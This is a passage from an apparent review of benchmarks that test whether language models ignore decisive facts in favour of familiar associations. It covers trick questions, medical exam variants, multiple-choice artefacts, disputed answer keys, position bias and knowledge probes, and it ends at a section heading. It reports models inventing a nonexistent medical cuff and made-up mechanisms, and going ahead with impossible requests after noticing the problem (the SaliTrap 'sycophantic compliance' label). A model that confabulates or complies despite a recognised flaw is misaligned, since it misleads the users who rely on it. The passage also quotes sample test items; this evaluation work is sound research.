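Other items state all the necessary facts. In one, a user documenting a toll error asks what to give the payroll office, which scans receipts. The toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund, so the right answer is a copy. A single score for the whole set therefore combines items where the model only has to read the constraint with items where it has to infer it.

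The 2026 results were as follows:

| Model | Errors out of 500 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (chat mode) | 182 | 36.4% |

Guessing would produce errors on half the questions, so even DeepSeek did clearly better than chance. The models also tended to fail on the same items. On 211 questions, at least one model was wrong. DeepSeek missed 182 of these and got the other 29 right, so at least 52 of Claude's 81 errors were on questions that DeepSeek also missed, compared with about 29 if their errors had been unrelated. Either shared associations or some ambiguous questions would explain this overlap.

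The set covers 13 areas of daily life, but nearly a third of its questions are about testing equipment or checking a vehicle's identifying number. These were also among the types that models missed most often. At least one model was wrong on 59% of the equipment questions and 56% of the vehicle questions. Hu and colleagues warn against concluding that these types are inherently harder, because the groups differ in size and were not designed for comparison.

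The models may also not have shared the associations behind the questions, since SWOW records what people think of when they see a single word. A model that always answered that the vehicle should be brought along would also do well on many of these items. Detecting such a model requires versions of the questions in which the constraint no longer applies, as in the test sets HOB and CORE-100.

### Trick questions written by hand

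For *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) collected reports of questions that models get wrong, including the car-wash test, sorted the errors into 20 categories, and wrote five questions for each. In one, the user's boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and they ask whether to walk or sail there. In another, the user's internet connection is down, and they wonder whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider.

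These two are clear cases of a familiar action that the situation rules out. Other categories, such as keeping track of nested negations or estimating exponential growth, have less to do with shortcut learning. The overall score is therefore only a rough guide to how often a model relies on shortcuts.

Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest of the eight models Tang tested in 2026, at 80.3%. GPT-5.4 without extended thinking scored 70.7%, and the much older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The models averaged 40% on the category that includes the boat question, one of the two hardest. Tang describes this average as near chance, but it combines GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which got none of these questions right in any run, with six models that averaged 53%. A model guessing between walking and sailing would be right about half the time, so a score of zero suggests a consistent bias toward the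 wrong action.

The scores for single categories are unreliable. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the totals of 300 answers per model imply only three, so each category score is based on 15 answers and one answer changes it by almost seven points. There is also no human baseline, so it is hard to know whether the three questions that all eight models failed in every run are difficult or have a wrong answer key.

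When Tang also translated the questions into Chinese, average accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 64.0%, so most of the errors do not depend on a particular English wording. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking improved from 77.3% to 83.3%.

SimpleBench is a larger collection that covers space and time, social situations and trick wording. It has 213 questions with six options each, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, and the reported score is a model's average over five runs. The standard prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning that always picks the most realistic answer. This may well make the model more careful, so the scores don't measure how it behaves when a user asks a question without warning.

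The best score has more than doubled since 2024:

| Date | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

The first two rows come from an earlier version of the SimpleBench website, and the third from a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. The latest row comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard as of 8 September published by the browser company Tabbit. That copy lists GPT-6 Astra Pro just behind, at 86.5%. By late November, the SimpleBench team had struck out the statement on its page that people outperform every tested model.

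The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%, but it comes from only nine people, who each answered 25 questions, according to Tabbit. With 225 answers, chance alone could shift the average by about five points either way, even if all nine were equally good at such questions. The leading models now score three points higher, which is only enough to show that they are at least about as good as these nine people on SimpleBench.

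GPT-4o mini, at the bottom of the November 2025 leaderboard, scored 10.7%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options. A model that only failed to understand the questions should have scored near the guessing rate. The lower score suggests that some wrong options drew it away from the correct one, as hard negatives are supposed to do.

### Medical questions with an unfamiliar answer

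Medical exam questions follow patterns that appear many times in models' training data. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how models perform when the expected answer is missing. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard collection of exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them.

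In March and April 2025 the researchers gave both versions of the 68 questions to six models and asked for step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and o3-mini's from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest drop, from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, although the article's text and table are inconsistent about which of them lost how much. Developers have since replaced all six models.

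A model that works through the medicine could still do worse on the altered questions, so Bedi and colleagues are too strict in expecting it to do equally well on both versions because the patient is the same. On the original question, a model only has to find the best option, whereas on the altered one it has to be confident that every other option is wrong before choosing "none of the other answers". It may also have learned that this answer is rarely correct in exams, which is a shortcut too, but about test-taking. Without doctors' scores on the altered questions, it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to models.

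Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 new questions instead of altering old ones. They designed the set, mARC-QA, to trigger the Einstellung effect, which in psychology means sticking with a familiar method when the problem calls for another. One question describes a patient on a blood thinner, which normally suggests a brain bleed, but the patient was born without a brain. In others, a test result is just past the usual threshold for treatment, but the threshold doesn't apply in that context. About half the questions include an option to seek more information first, which is sometimes the right answer.

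Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and o1 at 48%. One question involves a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. Rechecking a suspicious reading is normally good practice, and o1 recommended doing this on the forehead with a special cuff, but no such cuff exists.

The physicians scored 66%, so these questions are not as trivial as the car-wash question. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians gave an answer that the key marks wrong, which could mean that some of the keys are mistaken. Kim and colleagues argue against this because they would expect a model's answers to flawed questions to waver, and DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on 45% of the 20 and reliably wrong on 40%. This consistency is evidence against ambiguous questions but not against mistaken keys, because a model that always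 gave the medically better answer would count as reliably wrong if the key were mistaken.

*MedEinst* (2026) looks for the point at which the reasoning fails, which neither of the previous studies can locate. It examines what DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B wrote before they gave a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the model never mentioned the decisive evidence, and sometimes it mentioned the evidence but kept to the most common diagnosis without trying to rule it out. The more advanced models, GPT-5 in particular, sometimes invented a medical mechanism to make the contradictory finding fit. Telling a model to list all the evidence might help with the first kind of error, but it would do little when the model explains the evidence away.

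### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is the newest large set of easy questions. The researchers wrote new questions similar to ones that people on social media had shown models failing. Each question had to be easy to explain, easy for people to answer, and startling when a leading model got it wrong. The researchers expanded these questions into families of four closely related prompts, 544 in all, and tested 18 models. They released only about a fifth of the prompts, which makes it less likely that future models will train on the rest.

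The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly. Some of that drop is expected, since a model with a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get all four right only 89% of the time if its errors were independent. The stricter score is still more relevant to someone who wants to delegate a routine task without checking every result.

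Most of the remaining errors are probably not shortcuts. Visual perception accounts for 73% of wrong answers. One visual task is to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, and another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model that fails at these has most likely misread the picture. Familiar associations, such as coffee with steam, could play a part, but testing for that would require a matching picture in which the association holds. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbols, which points to a problem with perception.

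The other 27% of errors include more likely examples of shortcut learning, but not all of them qualify. Plain arithmetic mistakes, for example, need not involve a misleading association. The 16 prompts on commonsense and physical reasoning are the most similar to the car-wash question. Another 52 prompts give strict instructions that conflict with how the model would naturally write. Both groups are small parts of the exam, so its headline scores would change little if a model stopped using shortcuts altogether.

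### What selection does to a score

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Such rules make a test more useful for finding weaknesses, but its scores no longer reflect how often models fail in everyday use. Suppose a model mishandles 20 out of every 1,000 questions that users ask. If a researcher collects exactly those 20, the model will score 0% on the test, although it answers 98% of users' questions correctly. To recover the 98%, you would need to know how many questions the researcher tried and threw away, and whether they resembled what users ask.

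Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions from early 2025, is an extreme case. Its organisers rejected any question that leading models could answer (University of Sydney, 2026), so the low scores that followed, 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1, were by design.

Selection can also distort comparisons between models. If a researcher keeps only the questions that model A gets wrong, model B may look far better even if it makes just as many errors on the full set, because its errors are on other questions. Filtering with several models, as Kelly and colleagues did with five, reduces this problem but still puts those models at some disadvantage against models not used in the selection.

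When models sample their answers, chance has the opposite effect, because it lets easy questions into the set. With five models and four tries each, every question gets 20 answers. If each answer had a 97% chance of being right, 46% of questions would draw at least one error and pass the filter, even if all were equally hard. Some questions in such a set will therefore be easy for the same models on another try, which helps explain how a collection of past failures can produce scores of 96% to 98%.

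Selection is less formal in handwritten sets, where people write questions that they expect models to get wrong. Hu and colleagues state that their questions do not measure how common such errors are in the real world. To estimate that rate, someone would have to take a random sample of real requests and judge in each case whether a familiar association had led the model to ignore a fact that mattered.

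## Audits of multiple-choice tests: answers guessed from the options, and disputed answer keys

Most of the question sets in the previous section are multiple-choice, with one option marked as correct. This makes scoring easy, but the score then depends on the options and the answer key as well as on the model. Sometimes a model can guess the answer from the options alone, and sometimes the marked answer isn't the best one.

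### Hiding the question

In a partial-input test, researchers withhold part of each item and check whether a model still beats chance. Gururangan and colleagues ran one by hiding the premises of inference items. In the multiple-choice version, researchers hide the question and show only the options.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the answer marked correct from the options alone, then tested it on items not used in training.

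| Test | Chance | Score from options alone | Share beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |

The last column is the share of items the model would need to answer correctly without guessing to reach its score, if it guessed at random on the rest. The formula is (score − chance) ÷ (100% − chance). MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, and the model received neither the image nor the question.

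Models prompted with only the answer options do worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag, than on the original. A model trained to answer from the options alone did better on GoldenSwag, probably because training can pick up patterns that only show across thousands of items. One likely pattern is style, since a program wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings. Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options generally make answers easier to guess without the question. MMLU-Pro expands the exam questions in MMLU from four options to ten, with help from GPT-4 Turbo. This cut the chance score to 10%, but the trained model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

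These scores measure how easy it is to tell a test's right options from its wrong ones, not whether chat models do so. Without the extra training, the same Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options.

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced the words of each question with placeholders, without training any models. The average accuracy of three small models from 2024 fell only from 73% to 58% on HellaSwag. On a version of CommonsenseQA cut to four options, it fell from 83% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

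The same check would be useful for sets of hard negatives such as Real-Life Constrained QA, where the right answer is often to bring the vehicle along.

### Guessing the question from the options

A model that beats chance without the question may be using an artefact, an accidental cue in how people or programs wrote the options. It may also be inferring what the question probably was. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink. It could also choose the can after inferring that the question is about recycling, because the other three options don't degrade. This second route requires much of the knowledge that the question was written to test.

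The debate goes back to *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), which gave four models only the answer options from three datasets. The models beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer in 11 of the 12 model-dataset pairs. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 newer models only the options and examined some of their written reasoning to find out how they chose answers. GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

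The 180 pieces of reasoning sorted by strategy contained both kinds of guess. In one, the model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, the model recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed what the question was. When a model guessed the question and then picked the right answer, its guess matched the real question in 83% of cases on ARC, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong answer.

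This is good evidence that inference contributes, but the models may have seen the questions in training, although none of their guesses reproduced a question exactly. Their written reasoning also may not reflect what determined their answers. When the researchers planted obvious cues, such as duplicate options, the cues appeared in the reasoning, but the researchers still treat it as soft evidence.

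Changing the options is a more direct test. One ARC question asks which of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly by choosing the one item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the bottle.

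None of this shows what a model does when it can see the question. Balepur and Rudinger, in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 questions to test that. Chandak and colleagues cite their work when they concede that a model shown both the question and the options doesn't always use cues in the options.

### What BenchMarker flags

The BenchMarker toolkit tries to separate the two strategies automatically. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. Another model then judges whether the guess means the same as the real question. BenchMarker flags the item as having a shortcut if the models choose correctly but guess the wrong question. A majority vote settles disagreements. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with human annotators on 82% of 271 sampled items.

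This filter greatly reduces the share of suspect items on some tests. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the share falls from 83% to 6% once BenchMarker excludes items where the models guessed the question. The filter can also make the share too low, because a model may guess the question correctly and still choose its answer by a superficial cue.

If shortcuts inflated scores, models that see the full question should do better on items flagged for shortcuts than on the rest. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues audited 12 tests, and ten models showed this pattern on only one, SuperGPQA, where they averaged 53% on flagged items and 47% on the rest. On TruthfulQA they did worse on flagged items, averaging 60% compared with 78% on the rest. Removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking.

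Shortcuts may still matter. The flagged items are ones where strong models guessed the wrong question, and some of those questions may be harder because they are unusual or badly written. To isolate the effect of the cue, researchers would have to rewrite the options of the same items without it and compare scores.

Writing errors had a clearer effect. Models averaged 75% on items with at least two such errors and 83% on the others, and removing the faulty items moved some models by up to two places in the ranking. Some of these errors concern the answer key, such as when an option marked wrong is in fact right. According to BenchMarker, 10% of MMLU items and 22% of MMLU-Pro items have this error. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the key says "zero", but a language model had added "does not change", which means the same thing, as a wrong option.

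### When people disagree with the answer key

This problem is less obvious in everyday questions, because several answers can be reasonable. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, took 125 questions each from CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, a test about social situations. Five people rated each option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), giving 5,000 ratings in total. Nobody rated more than one option for the same question.

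In 22.4% of the questions, the marked answer did not have the highest average rating. In one question, Ash "redeemed themselves after retaking the test they failed", and the test-taker must choose how Ash will feel. The marked answer, "accomplished", averaged 3.6, while "relieved" averaged 4.2 and "proud" 4.8.

Some of the 22.4% of keys in dispute may still be correct, because an average of five ratings is noisy and people who saw all the options together chose the marked answer for about 71% of the disputed questions. But when Palta and colleagues inspected disputed questions, they found few without a visible problem, most often ambiguity or an option that didn't fit the question. GPT-4, long since superseded, matched the key on 54% of the disputed Social IQa questions and 90% of the others. People's agreement with the key fell less, from 94% to 71%.

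Mistakes in the answer key add noise to an ordinary test, but in a set of hard negatives they can look exactly like the error under study, because the model gives the familiar answer and the key marks it wrong. Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong makes this worse. Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 trick questions, and the familiar answer is defensible for 50 of them. A model gives the familiar answer to all 50 and also gets 10% of the other 950 wrong. The filtered set then contains 95 real errors and 50 disputed items, which raises the disputed share from 5% to 34%. With a better model that gets only 2% of the sound questions wrong, the disputed share is 72%. Apparent shortcuts therefore need more checking by hand when the model used for filtering is stronger.

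Plausibility ratings would be a poor way to check the answer key. People share many of the associations that mislead models, so they might well rate "walk" highly when the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A low rating for the marked answer could mean that the key is wrong or that the question misled the raters too.

### Free answers matched to a reference

One fix is to withhold the options. In answer matching, the model under test sees only the question and writes its own answer, and a second model judges whether this means the same as a reference answer. This grader doesn't have to solve the problem, so it can be a small model. Chandak and colleagues compared scoring methods on difficult maths problems with answers that a program could check. They measured agreement with the program's verdicts using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for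 the agreement expected by chance. A grader with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97, while multiple-choice scoring reached 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems that the model could not solve without the options.

This removes cues in the options but leaves the answer key unchanged. It also requires questions that have a single right answer and make sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of the items when they filtered for such questions, with large losses in law, psychology and history. They did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the grader by giving vague or multiple answers.

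Free text helps less with the car-wash question, because the question names both options. A model that associates short distances with walking can write "walk" as easily as select it. Free text also lets a model say that the answer depends on where the car is, but the grader then needs a rule for such replies. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, suggest asking the model to explain its choice and giving partial credit for a well-argued answer that differs from the key. The explanations would help to distinguish a defensible reading from a missed constraint, but someone has to grade them.

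*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) keeps the answer options but pools them across questions. For example, a model gets five questions about one passage and must choose the answer to each from a single list of all 20 options. Eliminating a few silly options then no longer helps much. On the QuALITY reading test, pooling lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score only from 95.5% to 92.3%, but it lowered the score of the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. Pooling can also create new disputes over the answer key, because an option written for one question may also answer another.

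### Human validation with an agreement threshold

People have to check disputed answer keys. A common rule is to keep an item only if, for example, four out of five people choose the marked answer. People also validated the questions in CORE-100. Such checks remove many ambiguous items, but they don't remove cues in the options, because people can agree on every answer in a test that a classifier solves without seeing the questions.

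Requiring four of five raters to agree on the answer also removes some of the best hard negatives. In the Rapidata poll, 71.5% of people chose "drive" for the car-wash question. At that rate, a panel of five would fall short of four "drive" votes 44% of the time, and the rule would reject the question. It may be better to point out the constraint to the raters and ask whether any reasonable reading still supports the familiar answer.

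Automated audits take less work but miss many flawed questions. Song and Park replaced all wrong options with the names of cities, which should make the right answer obvious, and reviewed the 30 items out of 4,000 that models still got wrong. The replacement had caused 21 of these failures, for instance when a question asked which option was *not* an example of something. Experts had found nine flawed questions in a sample of 373 from MMLU, and the method caught two of them.

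### Balancing the order of the options

Models can also favour an option for its letter or its place in the list. This matters for hard negatives because a preference for option A looks like a shortcut if the familiar answer usually comes first. *GYROval* (2026) cites earlier work in which reordering the options lowered performance by 13% to 75%.

The effect is now smaller in large models, but it hasn't disappeared. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. These are the gaps in percentage points, without the models' built-in thinking modes:

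| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

The usual remedy is to ask each question several times with the options reordered, so that every option appears equally often in every position. *GYROval* calls this the only workable remedy for hosted models that return just text. Reordering stops the placement of the right answers from favouring one model over another, but averaging the results across orders can hide how a model behaves.

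*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows that when the orders of the answer options are balanced, a common bias score is the product of the flip rate and the positional skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the order of the options. The positional skew measures how unevenly those changing answers are spread across the option letters. A model with a flip rate of 40% and a skew of 0.05 gets the same score, 0.02, as one with a flip rate of 10% and a skew of 0.2, although the first is far less consistent.

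In one set of tests, combining a model's probabilities for one order of the options and its reverse removed about a third of the flips, but partly by producing the same wrong answer in both orders. This method doesn't correct errors caused by an option's content. For example, a model that wrongly chooses "walk" in either position has a flip rate of zero on that question.

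## Tests of whether the model knew the fact it ignored

A model may answer wrongly because it does not know the deciding fact, even when the answer key is sound and the order of the options is balanced. A knowledge probe, which is a question about that fact in a separate conversation, helps to rule this out. A correct answer to the probe is weaker evidence that the model knows the fact if the answer was easy to guess or the wording helped.

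### EUREQA, a forerunner

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains*, checked for knowledge of the facts before testing reasoning. Their test set, EUREQA, has 2,991 questions about unnamed people and things. A question might describe a director through an unnamed actor, the actor through an unnamed TV series, and so on until it reaches a named film. Hiding the names removes helpful associations but leaves misleading ones. For example, one model identified the founder of a rocket company as Elon Musk when the answer was Jeff Bezos. GPT-4, now an old model, answered 62% of the hard five-step questions correctly with two worked examples in the prompt. Two doctoral students who could search the underlying database averaged 95% on a sample of 50.

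In the knowledge check, ChatGPT judged whether each fact was correct. The right answer was always "yes", so a model that tends to agree would have passed without knowing the facts. The check also left out the other models in the test.

In a follow-up, Li, Zhou and colleagues put the relevant database entries into the prompt, and GPT-4 still scored only 62%. This is better evidence that missing facts were not the main problem. But each entry could list up to 20 candidates, so the model still had to work through the whole chain, and it could fail at that without being misled by an association. GPT-4 scored higher when the names in the question were closely related to the answer, as expected if it were using a shortcut, but those questions may also be easier for other reasons.

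### Scientist QA

Hu and colleagues reduced the reasoning to one comparison. Each item in Scientist QA, the companion to their everyday questions, describes a scientist and asks which of two candidates fits. They began with profiles of 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages, listing details such as fields, awards and education. After removing the names, they converted each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored every pair of scientists:

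score = similarity of the two embeddings × n ÷ (n + 7)

Here n is the number of details in the shorter profile. The second factor lowers the score of pairs that look alike only because one profile is nearly empty. With n = 7, for example, it halves the score. Hu and colleagues kept 2,958 of the highest-scoring pairs out of about 41 million possible pairs.

For each of the 2,958 pairs, Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists and then added a fact that rules out one of them. ChatGPT screened the items for faults, and a final round of proofreading removed 33, leaving 2,925, so the ChatGPT screening apparently removed no pair permanently.

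One item describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lectures and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The candidates are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Two separate probes ask whether each man received the prize. A model that answers "yes" for Einstein and "no" for Witten has the information needed to choose Witten.

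These are the 2026 results for four models, all since replaced by newer ones, at their lower reasoning settings:

| Model | Error rate | Error rate when both probes were right | Share of errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |

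Gemini has the highest share in the last column mainly because it got both probes right on 97% of all items, so most of its errors were bound to fall in that group. The error rates are more informative than these shares. Claude chose the wrong scientist on 19% of the items where it got both probes right and on 40% of the others, so knowing the facts made the error much less common but did not prevent it.

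Some of the right probe answers may be luck, because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. If a model guesses at random whenever it lacks a fact, then on items where it knows only one of the two facts, it should get the other probe right about as often as wrong. It should also choose the wrong scientist at least as often when that guess is right as when it is wrong. Claude got exactly one probe right on 667 items and chose the wrong scientist on 266 of them. Lucky guesses would then account for roughly 250 of the 424 errors it made with both probes right, and the rest would be about a quarter of all its errors instead of 61%. The same calculation leaves more than half of Gemini's errors but hardly any of DeepSeek's at its higher reasoning setting. It may overcount lucky guesses, because a wrong probe answer can also come from a firm false belief rather than a guess. But the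 61% is better read as an upper estimate until someone repeats the probes in several wordings.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare two things, such as the lengths of two rivers, and separately asked for the number for each. A model's own numbers gave the right ranking more often than its direct comparison did. Luck matters less in this design and cannot explain the gap, because made-up numbers and guessed comparisons would both give the right ranking half the time.

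### What happens when the facts are in the prompt

Hu and colleagues also ran Scientist QA with both scientists' full profiles in the prompt. Six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting then made no errors, and the worst, DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, erred on 3.4% of items. So the models could compare two scientists when the prompt included the facts, whereas extra facts did not improve GPT-4's performance on EUREQA.

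This result does not show where the models go wrong when the profiles are missing. A model may recall Einstein's prize when asked directly but not while matching a longer description, or it may recall the prize in both cases but give it too little weight. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model can state at once, facts that it can state only after reasoning, and facts that it has stored but cannot retrieve at all. A correct answer to a probe rules out the last case, but the fact may still be hard to retrieve in another context.

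The absence of errors also shows that the answer key agrees with the profiles, but the profiles may be incomplete. All eight settings missed the same ten questions. One of them is about political office, and its key lists Joseph-Louis Lagrange as the right answer and François Arago as the wrong one. If the deciding fact was that the person never held political office, the key is doubtful, because Lagrange sat in Napoleon's Senate. Such errors in the key should rarely count as ignored knowledge, because the probes depend on the same fact, and a model that knew about Lagrange's seat would fail one of them.

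Gemini wrote the items and may have favoured facts it could recall easily, which could help explain its low error rate. Hu and colleagues therefore advise against ranking it against the other models. They base their conclusion on all four model families making errors on items where they had answered both probes correctly. They also wrote 1,500 similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. GPT-5.2 got 11.4% of them wrong, about the same as its error rate on scientists.

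### Whether famous names mislead the models

Hu and colleagues found that every model at every setting made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, though one might expect more errors if common associations cause them. They measured fame by the length of a scientist's Wikipedia page, its views from 2020 to 2025 and its number of external links. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions. Claude at its lower setting erred on 17% of those questions and on 34% of the rest.

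Hu and colleagues propose that the misleading links are between people and particular attributes, such as awards or universities. This explanation fits their key-task model, but the data do not establish it because nobody measured how strongly the training text links these scientists to these attributes.

The result could also come from differences in knowledge. Most models know that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, so they can easily rule him out, but the fact that rules out an obscure candidate is harder to recall. The probes give this explanation some support. When models answered exactly one probe correctly, they made more errors if they had missed the fact about the wrong candidate than if they had missed the one about the right candidate (46% against 32% for GPT-5.2 at its higher setting). Models could therefore have a bias towards famous names that their better knowledge of famous people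 outweighs. Comparing error rates only on items with both probes right would help to separate these effects, but Hu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Lehmann and colleagues did separate them, though for a different kind of question. In a balanced subset of their comparisons, popularity varied independently of the order of the two names, their word associations, and whether the model's own numbers gave the right ranking. Models were slightly but consistently more likely to be right when the right answer was also the more popular one, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.25. This effect may not carry over to Scientist QA, because famous mountains and cities do tend to be large, whereas fame is a weaker guide to where someone studied.

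### SaliTrap: impossible requests hidden among numbers

Scientist QA states the deciding fact and tests whether the model applies it. In SaliTrap, which Wu and colleagues published in July 2026, the model has to notice by itself that a request cannot work. The 1,145 requests, originally in Chinese, contain about six irrelevant numbers each and fall into four types:

- Missing prerequisite (195 requests), such as carrying sand in a funnel with an open outlet.
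- Environmental mismatch (164), such as navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field.
- Temporal or physiological violation (301), such as planning to study the day after tomorrow to raise the score of an exam that is already over.
- Rule mismatch (485), such as paying at a supermarket with tokens from an amusement park.

The token request gives the number of tokens, their face value, the price of the goods and a discount, then asks for the amount due and the change.

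A language model judges each response and gives it one of five labels. In a "strict pass", the model being tested points out the problem early and declines the task. In "sycophantic compliance", it notices the problem early but does the task anyway. In a "CoT hijacked" response, named after the chain of thought that models write before answering, it starts working with the numbers and notices the problem only later. In a "hard fail", it never mentions the problem, and in a "refusal", it declines without showing that it understood why.

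These rules can penalise a helpful answer. Suppose a model replies that the supermarket won't accept tokens, then calculates that the user will owe 250 yuan in cash after the discount. The judge could label this sycophantic compliance because the model gave the calculation after the warning, even though the user now knows that the tokens won't work and how much cash to bring.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest strict pass rate of the 12 models, at 54.8%, and eight models were below 30%. Four of the 12 (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues had used them to select difficult requests. Wu and colleagues describe missing prerequisites as the hardest type and rule mismatches as the easiest. This holds for Claude Opus 4.7, which passed 30% on missing prerequisites and 63% on rule mismatches, but GPT-5.5 did best on missing prerequisites.

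### Problems with the Sycophancy Index

Wu and colleagues also wanted to measure how often a model goes ahead after noticing the problem. Their Sycophancy Index is

complied ÷ (complied + hijacked)

The index is 86% for GLM-5.1, which the paper describes as the model complying over 80% of the time in the rare cases where it notices something wrong. But the formula leaves out strict passes, in which the model also noticed the problem and then declined. GLM-5.1 passed 27.1% of requests and complied with 44.0%, so it noticed the problem quite often. Adding the 7.0% of hijacked responses implied by the index brings the cases where it noticed to 78.1%, and GLM-5.1 complied in about 56% of those (44.0 ÷ 78.1). The same correction lowers the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 from 53% to 17%.

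Even the corrected figures are uncertain, because the published rates do not add up. Each response has exactly one label, so the shares should total 100%:

| Model | Strict pass | Hard fail | Complied | Sum of these three | Hijacked, implied by the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% | 99.4% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% | 99.6% | 10.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 7.0% |
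| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 59.7% | 16.1% | 99.6% | 17.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 59.0% | 23.8% | 91.6% | 12.0% |

For 11 of the 12 models, the first three labels account for at least 98.8% of responses, so at most 1.2% could be hijacked. MiniMax-M2.7's share is lower, but its total also exceeds 100% once the hijacked responses are included. Perhaps the hard-fail rate includes the hijacked responses, which would make the totals possible but contradict the definition of a hard fail. If there were hardly any hijacked responses, GLM-5.1's corrected figure would be 62% instead of 56%, and its index would be close to 100%.

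### Asking the models again

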